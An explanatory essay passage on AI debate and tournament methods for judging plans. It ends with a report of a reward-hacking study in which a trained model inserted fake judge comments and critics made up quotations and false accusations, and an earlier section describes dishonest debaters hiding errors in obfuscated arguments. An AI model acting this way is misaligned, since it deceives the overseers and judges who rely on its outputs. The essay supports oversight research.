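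*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business game. Groups that used dialectical inquiry positioned themselves better for the long term than groups that used the other two methods. They were also more satisfied, unlike participants in earlier experiments.

These results support the general idea of criticising plans before choosing one. However, the main studies scored recommendations and assumptions that no company acted on. The scores could rise if arguing made a group's report look more thorough without improving its plan. The participants also had little reason to deceive one another, unlike AI debaters trained to win.

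Researchers can avoid the scoring problem by building a right answer into the task. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate without the others. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one, while initial disagreement helped. The task resembles a choice between plans, but because it has a right answer, it can't show how to score choices that have none.

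### Three plans in a circle

The two-statement game requires a judge whose rankings are consistent, but even a careful council can rank plans inconsistently. Suppose it ranks three plans on three criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Plan | Flood protection | Wildlife | Keeping the neighbourhood together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Marsh | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Between any two plans, the council prefers the one that wins on more criteria. The buyout beats the wall on protection and wildlife. The wall beats the marsh on protection and on keeping the neighbourhood together. The marsh beats the buyout on wildlife and on keeping the neighbourhood together, so every plan loses to one of the others.

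The verdict now depends only on the order of speaking, because whoever speaks second wins. If Alice proposes the buyout, Bob wins by proposing the marsh. If she proposes the marsh, he wins with the wall, and if she proposes the wall, he wins with the buyout.

Since Alice loses with any of the three plans, she also has no reason to learn to prefer them to a fourth plan that is worse than all of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could speak simultaneously if one position in the speaking order has an advantage. Here, that would turn the game into rock, paper, scissors. At equilibrium each debater would pick one of the three plans at random and never propose the fourth, so the debate would rule out the worst plan but still not choose between the other three. Irving and colleagues also suggest holding two debates with the order reversed, which would give each debater one win.

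A group's preferences can also form a circle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the councillors care only about protection, a third only about wildlife and a third only about the neighbourhood. Majority votes between pairs of plans will produce the same circle. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

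The circle arises because the council counts how many criteria a plan wins and ignores by how much. If it gave every advantage a dollar value and added them up, each plan would have a single total, and totals can't go in a circle. But the councillors might not be able to agree on the dollar values. In that case, a judge can still find any circles by comparing every pair of plans, which for ten plans means 45 comparisons. This test needs no answer key, but it gives up the saving that made the two-statement game attractive.

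### A tournament of research proposals

Google has built a system that ranks proposals by having them compete in pairs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it generates hypotheses and plans for testing them. A scientist writes a research goal, and several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, work on it.

1. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
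2. Another reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs.
4. Another agent writes new hypotheses by improving or combining the leading ones. These enter the tournament too, and the originals stay in it.
5. A final agent looks for recurring criticisms and passes them on to the others for the next round.
6. The scientist reads a ranked list and chooses what to test.

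In one project on leukaemia drugs, writing the goal took an expert less than an hour and reviewing the results took about three hours.

The reviewing agent breaks a hypothesis down into assumptions and checks each one separately. When it finds an error, it judges whether the hypothesis depends on that assumption. If so, the error can eliminate the hypothesis; otherwise, another agent can fix the error later. The tournament determines whether a flaw is bad enough to rank the hypothesis below a rival.

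The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players developed to compare people who have never played each other. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. A hypothesis with rating *R* has an expected chance of beating a rival of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>rival</sub> − *R*)/400</sup>).

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if it had the lower rating. With a step size of 32, often used in chess, a match between two hypotheses rated 1,200 leaves the winner at 1,216 and the loser at 1,184.

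The ranking agent compares only some pairs, favouring matches between similar hypotheses and giving priority to new and highly rated ones. It compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and gives the others a single comparison. Unlike the 2018 debate game, this process has no weaker judge and no training that rewards a debater for winning. The agent simulates the argument and picks the winner itself.

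Ratings can also hide a circle, in which each plan beats one rival and loses to the other. Suppose the buyout, the wall and the marsh all start at 1,200 with a step size of 32. The buyout beats the wall, and then the wall beats the marsh. The buyout now has 1,216 points, the wall 1,201 and the marsh 1,183, which looks like a clear ranking. Then the marsh beats the buyout, and all three end up within two points of 1,200. If the tournament had instead stopped after the wall beat the marsh and the marsh beat the buyout, the wall would be on top. Even after all three matches, you can't tell from the ratings whether the plans are equally good or beat one another in a circle. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge Elo's limitations and cite a study of such circles, but they consider its ratings a good proxy for relative quality.

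### What the ratings predict

Gottweis and colleagues first checked the ratings by giving the system multiple-choice questions with known answers, treating each question as a research goal. The questions covered biology, physics and chemistry and came from a difficult test called GPQA. They grouped the answers by rating, in steps of 50 points, and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. Because some questions were easier than others, they compared each group with 32 answers per question from Gemini alone. The top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time.

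They also tested single matches in which one of the two ideas was right. Across 2,000 matches, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate a debate worked no better than simply asking it to compare the ideas, but the debate did better with the newer 2.5 version. In 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, the debate did better with both models. When simply asked to compare, the older model also tended to favour whichever idea came second, and the debate almost eliminated this bias.

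These tests show that the ratings carry information about correctness. However, each multiple-choice question has one right answer, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the tournament can rank plans that all have flaws.

The evidence about open research goals is weaker. Across 203 goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones, but the system gave those ratings itself. Experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

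Experts can agree about the quality of plans, though. Two groups of cancer specialists, nine people in all, scored the same 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Their scores had a correlation of 0.745, and most were favourable. Gottweis and colleagues say the scores may be high partly because an oncologist had already removed the implausible proposals.

Laboratory tests provided an outside check. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked leukaemia drugs, and laboratory workers tested five of them on cancer cells. Three reduced the cells' survival. In a second round, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier evidence of working against leukaemia, and experts chose three. One of them, KIRA6, worked, and was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison.

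Four successes out of eight is encouraging for drugs that weren't approved for the disease. But the laboratory tested only highly ranked drugs that experts had also picked, so we can't tell from the results whether a lower-ranked drug would have done worse. The town likewise can't tell whether its rejected plans would have done worse, but the researchers could easily check by also testing a few drugs from the bottom of the list.

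A stricter test used a research group's then-unpublished discovery about how bacteria spread antibiotic-resistance genes. Given only brief background, Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism as its top-ranked hypothesis after two days. This is good evidence that the system can find a right answer, but it is only one case, and the researchers already knew the answer.

### Tournaments since Co-Scientist

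Nature published the Co-Scientist paper in May 2026 alongside a paper on Robin, another research system. According to Nature Asia, both teams designed their systems to work with scientists, with a scientist always involved.

Other systems have adopted the tournament. *EvoScientist* (2026) rates research ideas for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Its developers chose Elo because it can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgments and doesn't require the judge to give every idea a meaningful absolute score. This helps with plans because a council may find it easier to choose the buyout over the wall than to give each a mark out of ten. The system also records which directions worked and failed in earlier projects, so some of its criticism draws on results.

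*EvoSci* (2026) uses a simpler tournament. A model sees two ideas, is told that a leading AI conference accepted one and rejected the other, and has to pick the accepted one. The winner gets a point, and after five rounds the points determine the ranking. The model has to choose even if both ideas are bad or it can't rank them, so the final ranking can look more decisive than the judgments behind it.

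Tests with human judges suggest that ratings order things more reliably than they measure the distance between them. *AInstein* (2025) compared solutions to research problems using two sets of human preferences, one of which came from its own researchers' votes on anonymous pairs. Both put a system built on GPT-OSS-120B ahead of one built on a Mistral model. But the lead was 180 points in the researchers' ranking, which corresponds to winning about 74% of matches, and 26 points in the other, or about 54%. A council deciding whether one plan is better by enough to justify moving 200 families would want to know which lead is accurate.

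*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, distinguishes ideas a system has judged novel from ideas an outside test has shown to be valid. It finds that debates and tournaments mostly optimise a stand-in for quality and then trust it, and that only a few systems reach an outside test. It counts Co-Scientist among these because of the laboratory work. The town's council could run the same kind of tournament on its three plans, but it has no laboratory for testing the winner.

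## Claims the judge cannot check

The council has no laboratory, so it has to decide based on what the debaters can show it. Debate should make this manageable by reducing a large dispute to one final claim that the judge can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it and says that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a step that relies on outside code, the first quotes that code's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

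### Where a dispute about the wall ends

In the original dispute, Alice defends the wall and puts its failure rate at 5%, while Bob defends the buyout and puts the wall's failure rate at 20%. Bob argues that water would seep under the wall and wash away the sand it stands on. Alice says there is no sand. Bob points to the drilling logs, which show sand at a depth of four metres. The council can read the logs, just as the programmer could look up the version number.

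But Alice can accept that there is sand and say that it would rarely wash out from under a footing as deep as this one. The only evidence on that is an engineer's estimate of 15%. The council can confirm that the engineer made the estimate and is qualified to make it, but can't look up whether it is right. So the dispute over the failure rate ends in two kinds of claim, and a dispute over the whole plan can end in four.

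| Kind of final claim | Example from the town | What the council can do |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The logs show sand at four metres | Read the logs |
| Expert judgment | An engineer puts the chance of a washout at 15% | Ask other engineers |
| Forecast | The wall would fail in 20% of major floods | Build the wall and wait for floods |
| Value | A household's move outweighs $15,000 of flood damage | Decide for itself |

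Asking more engineers shows what engineers believe. If they all learned from the same handbook, ten of them may add little to one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. For example, testing one randomly chosen requirement out of 50 in a conference schedule has at least a 2% chance of finding a conflict if there is one.

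Records can meet this standard. Suppose Alice says that none of 200 drilling logs shows sand, when 20 of them do. A clerk who reads one log at random has a 10% chance of catching her, and reading 29 random logs raises that to about 95%. But more checks also create more chances for mistakes. In the method Zhang and colleagues propose, a claim fails as soon as one check fails, so a clerk who misreads one log in 100 would wrongly reject a true claim about a quarter of the time when checking 29 logs.

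Nobody knows the chance that a second engineer would expose a bad estimate, so asking one wouldn't count as evidence in this strict sense. Zhang and colleagues also limit their model to statements that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover claims about the value of a household's move.

### When the judge sees only a few facts

Even a judge who can check every claim may go wrong by hearing too few of them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, called features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them, such as how likely the wall is to hold. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates correctly on every revealed feature but ignores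 the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could test the claim and punish the lie. The assumption that the judge can test claims suits drilling logs much better than engineers' estimates.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the final answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that debate handles badly.

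- On an unfair question, one side needs a much longer argument. Suppose the wall holds only if all 12 of its sections are sound, which they are, and the judge starts out thinking that each has an even chance. If each debater may reveal six facts, Alice can show that six sections are sound, while Bob reveals things that don't matter. The judge ends up giving the wall a one in 64 chance.
- On an unstable question, every new fact can reverse the judge's opinion. If the answer depends on whether an even or an odd number of switches is on, and the judge expects most to be off, the judge will feel sure after each revelation and then change sides at the next.
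- Some questions allow distractions. Bob reveals that the wall's steel failed an inspection, and Alice has to spend a turn explaining that the supplier replaced it. If Bob has enough such problems in stock, Alice never gets to make her own case.

Swapping the speaking order, the test suggested earlier for debates about values, also exposes some of these failures. Suppose the judge gives the wall a 70% chance of holding when Alice speaks last and 30% when Bob does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate can then be wrong by at least 20 percentage points, even if both sides play perfectly. But a small gap doesn't prove that the judge is right. In the 12-section example, the judge ends at one in 64 whoever speaks last.

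### Many weak reasons against a few strong ones

Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence, so that it shifts the odds by the same factor whatever else the judge has heard. Kovařík and Carey think this is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, as in choosing a car. When the evidence is independent, each debater reveals their strongest evidence first, the order of speaking makes no difference, and only one answer is best for both sides. The remaining error depends on the evidence the debaters had no time to reveal.

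That error can still determine the choice between plans. Suppose the council starts with even odds that the wall is the better plan. Bob has three strong points, each of which halves those odds. Alice has 12 weak points, each of which multiplies them by 1.3. All 15 points together give the wall about a 74% chance of being better. If each side can make only three points, the chance is about 22%.

The judge can sometimes tell that this might have happened. If debaters start with their strongest points, anything Alice left out is worth at most as much as her last point. A judge who knows that nine points remain can work out that they would multiply the wall's odds by up to 10.6 if they all favoured it, which is enough to reverse the verdict. Kovařík and Carey also show that short debates work well when each new detail can matter at most half as much as the one before it. The error after 25 arguments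 from each side is then at most about 3% of the largest possible difference. Plans that depend on a few dominant facts may come close to meeting this condition.

Alice could also get around the limit by making a single claim that her 12 points together multiply the odds by 23. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to save time, but they consider them critical to debate's success because a debater has to stay consistent with its earlier claims, which should be easier for the one telling the truth. But the judge can't check a claim like this by looking at a single fact, so if Alice exaggerates, Bob has to find out where.

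### Arguments too large to refute

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in experiments with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from late 2019 over short but confusing physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

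Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. The researchers therefore required that in each round, the debaters back their positions with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

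Barnes and colleagues chose questions that had one clear answer for anyone who understood them. Several caused trouble because they turned out to have a reasonable case for a second answer, as many value questions would. A question about slinkies was also a problem, because videos showed what the toy did but nobody could explain why. The researchers didn't expect debate to work if a debater could only say that the evidence pointed a certain way. An experienced engineer may be in this position, knowing roughly how often walls on sand fail but unable to derive the figure. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the expert judgments and values that a dispute about the wall could come down to.

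The structured rules also gave dishonest debaters a way to win, because an argument counted as correct if nobody could show a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano returned to this in their 2020 post *Debate update*. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio edition of the post, they fixed a series of problems in the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for this, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, and thought it might be an important limit on debate.

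In the town, Alice might present a computer analysis with 500 parts that puts the wall's failure rate at 5%. Bob knows from similar walls that the rate must be closer to 20%, so at least one part is wrong, but finding it would take him a year. Alice may not know where the error is either. If Bob has to name the faulty part, he can only guess, with a 1 in 500 chance of being right if there is a single error. The judge can't infer anything from his failure, because Bob would also fail to find an error in a sound analysis.

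This danger seems greater for plans than for physics puzzles, since forecasts about large projects naturally come from large models. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by having Alice write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For the software example, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would save much less work than it was meant to.

### Putting the burden on the person who argues

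In prover-estimator debate, Bob does not need to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely its parts are to be true.

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can settle.

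In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which claim to attack. Here Alice has to find fault with Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither can find a flaw in the other's work.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's 500 parts is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 99.8% chance of being right. That is correct as far as Alice can tell, so she can't expect to gain by disputing any of the figures. Yet one part is certain to be wrong, so the analysis fails. The general proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. He finds them by repeatedly playing her own strategy against itself. This works only once her strategy is fixed, so the guarantee holds for an equilibrium in which Alice commits first and Bob responds.

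Now suppose all 500 parts are right. Bob can still give each one a 99.8% chance of being right. Alice can object that this is too low, but the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, too small for her to win on reliably, so she loses even though her argument is sound.

The protocol therefore needs a stability condition similar to the one in doubly-efficient debate. Small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect whether the original claim is true. The 500-part analysis is unstable because its conclusion needs every part to be right. If the conclusion needed only 300 of the 500 parts to be right, Bob's doubts would barely affect it. In the software example, Alice would provide many overlapping tests, so Bob could doubt any one of them and still believe the program works.

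In 2026, three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of the paper's 2025 version. The original definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others, while the corrected one uses the probability of each claim by itself.

An honest estimator wins on average against a false argument, even an unstable one. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for a conclusion, even if many unstable arguments for it exist. The protocol's designers therefore say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because at worst, instability leads the judge to reject something true.

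Rejecting a sound argument is riskier for a plan than for a proof. If a judge wrongly rejects a correct proof, mathematicians can wait for a better one. If the council rejects the wall because Alice's sound argument is too delicate, it will choose the buyout or leave the coast unprotected, and either might be worse. The council could ask each side to act as prover for its own plan, but it might find both arguments too delicate and still have to choose.

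### What the sensitive-debate protocol changes

Despite its title, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., 2026) covers exactly the same class of stable problems, but it requires less of the debaters. Bob only has to understand Alice's argument well enough to see where an error could be. He no longer has to estimate how likely each claim is or work out which ones are false.

Bob gives each of Alice's smaller claims a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least one. The smallest total weight across all her claims that meets this condition, written ρ, measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a claim at random in proportion to the weights, and if her conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance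 of picking a false claim.

In Li and colleagues' example, where Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her, though a majority would be enough, ρ is 4. For an analysis that needs all 500 parts to be right, ρ is 500. An argument that rests on a single claim has a ρ of 1, because Bob picks that claim.

When claims split into further claims, the chances of catching an error at each level multiply. With three levels and 99 claims at each split, there are about 970,000 final claims. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 190 debates raise that to 95%. The judge settles at most one final claim in each debate. So designers can allow more delicate arguments if they are willing to run more debates.

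Better rules can't remove the need for most of these human answers. Li and colleagues prove that any method that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions needs a number of answers proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels. In the three-level example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 answers, even when an honest Bob helps the judge. Getting by with fewer would require learning something about how people form their judgments instead of only collecting them, and Li and colleagues don't know how to do that.

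### Whether arguments for plans qualify

Arguments for plans often add up many weak considerations, which could make them more stable. Suppose there are 30 equally important considerations, and the wall is better if more than half of them favour it. If Alice says that 20 do, five would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, and ρ is 4. With 300 considerations, 200 of which favour the wall, ρ is still 4. So a plan can rest on hundreds of uncertain points and still be easy to check, as long as well over half of them favour it.

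If only 16 of the 30 favour the wall, one error is enough to remove the majority, and ρ rises to 16. The council may not lose much by choosing wrongly if the two plans are about equally good, but their consequences can differ greatly even when the count is close. Alice might also argue that her plan will work because all 30 of its steps will succeed, which gives a ρ of 30. If the plan needs only 20 of those steps and she still claims that all 30 will succeed, ρ falls below 3. Plans with room for failure are therefore easier to defend in this kind of debate, which seems a useful bias.

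Both debaters also have to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the smaller claims. If the question is whether the literature supports a method, a majority of papers might be enough. For the wall, the rule has to set how much flood damage outweighs moving a family, so the council has to settle that disputed value before the debate begins. Each smaller claim needs a yes-or-no answer. The debaters can ask whether the failure rate is above 10%, but that is harder for a judge to answer than whether a log shows sand.

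The protocol's most serious difficulty is that it relies on the judge to get the final claims right. Suppose all 20 of Alice's considerations come from the same flood model, and the model is wrong. Bob will pick a false claim every time, but he wins only if the council can see that it is false. If the council trusts the model, it will get the same wrong answer in every check, and running the debate 190 times won't help. Stability protects the council against scattered mistakes but not against a mistake it makes everywhere. Such mistakes are probably rare for claims about records. They are more likely for forecasts, because the council has no outcomes to learn from.

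### Experiments with known answers

These results depend on how well real judges and debaters behave, which researchers have mostly tested on questions with answer keys. Carro and colleagues summarise two influential experiments from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue over a text that the judges couldn't read. Debate helped the judges, both humans and weaker AI models, partly because it gave them information they lacked. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested questions where the debaters had no hidden text. On those questions, debate gave little advantage over asking the judge directly, and it sometimes reduced accuracy.

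Both teams could score verdicts because they knew the right answers. Their results suggest that debate will help the council more when a debater can produce a drilling log the council hasn't seen than when both sides interpret facts it already has. Neither experiment asked judges to choose a course of action, so this extends the results from questions to plans.

For their 2026 experiments, which used no hidden text, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten technologies that few people know well. They recruited judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

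The 507 people took part in five experiments. Two of them produced the earlier comparison, in which a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and a single AI adviser didn't help. In the third, people answered a question about a related statement after the debate, to test whether they had learned something more general. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

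The last two experiments added group discussion after the debate, either among people or between one person and two AI models. The discussion didn't help much. In the groups of people, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When the researchers instead combined people's separate verdicts by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher.

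So a council might have its members read a debate separately and then vote, giving more weight to those who feel sure. But these researchers tested confidence on questions whose answers were already known. People may feel just as sure about a forecast and be right less often.

AI judges responded very differently. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, so reading both sides seems to have reinforced the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

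Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models with varied personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers can't tell whether the variety of models or of personas made the difference.

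Debate seems to help most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The models probably knew most of the relevant facts from training, so they had less to gain than people did.

Carro and colleagues scored every verdict against an answer key, though they wrote the key themselves and no experts in the ten fields checked it. The results show that debate can help people judge claims about established facts, which are the easiest kind of final claim in the town's dispute. The judges also knew that one of two statements was true. The council doesn't know that either Alice's 5% or Bob's 20% is right, because the wall's real failure rate might be 12%.

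### Training a critic against a judge

The judges in those experiments read debates between models that had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to debate and studied the effect on the judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one AI model's verdicts are used to train another. Reward hacking here means exploiting the judge's mistakes.

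The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solutions also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a third version that trained the model directly on the right answers.

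Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the other player. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge roughly maintained its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The best accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with the answer key. The gain of about two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters for tasks without an answer key, where developers have no way to know when to stop training.

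In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think training by debate leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. Even with the word limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It did this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it earned no reward for agreeing. Plans leave much more room than mathematics for arguments over wording.

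In a variation closer to the council's situation, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy seen with the stronger judge and a single critique, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. So an extra round can partly make up for a judge that can't work out the answer, at least when one of the debaters can.

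Two smaller results are discouraging for plans. Early runs that allowed the judge to declare a draw did no better than training without a critic, or did worse, and a draw will often be the right verdict on a plan. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic could learn to recognise which solutions were right but was slow to learn to persuade the judge, which may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent. A critic who is right about the sand under the wall could have the same trouble persuading a council.

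Kenton and colleagues leave "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic way of scoring answers, to future work. They warn that without an objective truth, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Developers could already run this kind of training on plans, since it needs only the judge's verdicts. But the researchers discovered that their first model was fooling the judge because they could see its accuracy falling as its reward rose. With plans, they would see the reward rise but have no measure of accuracy to compare it with.
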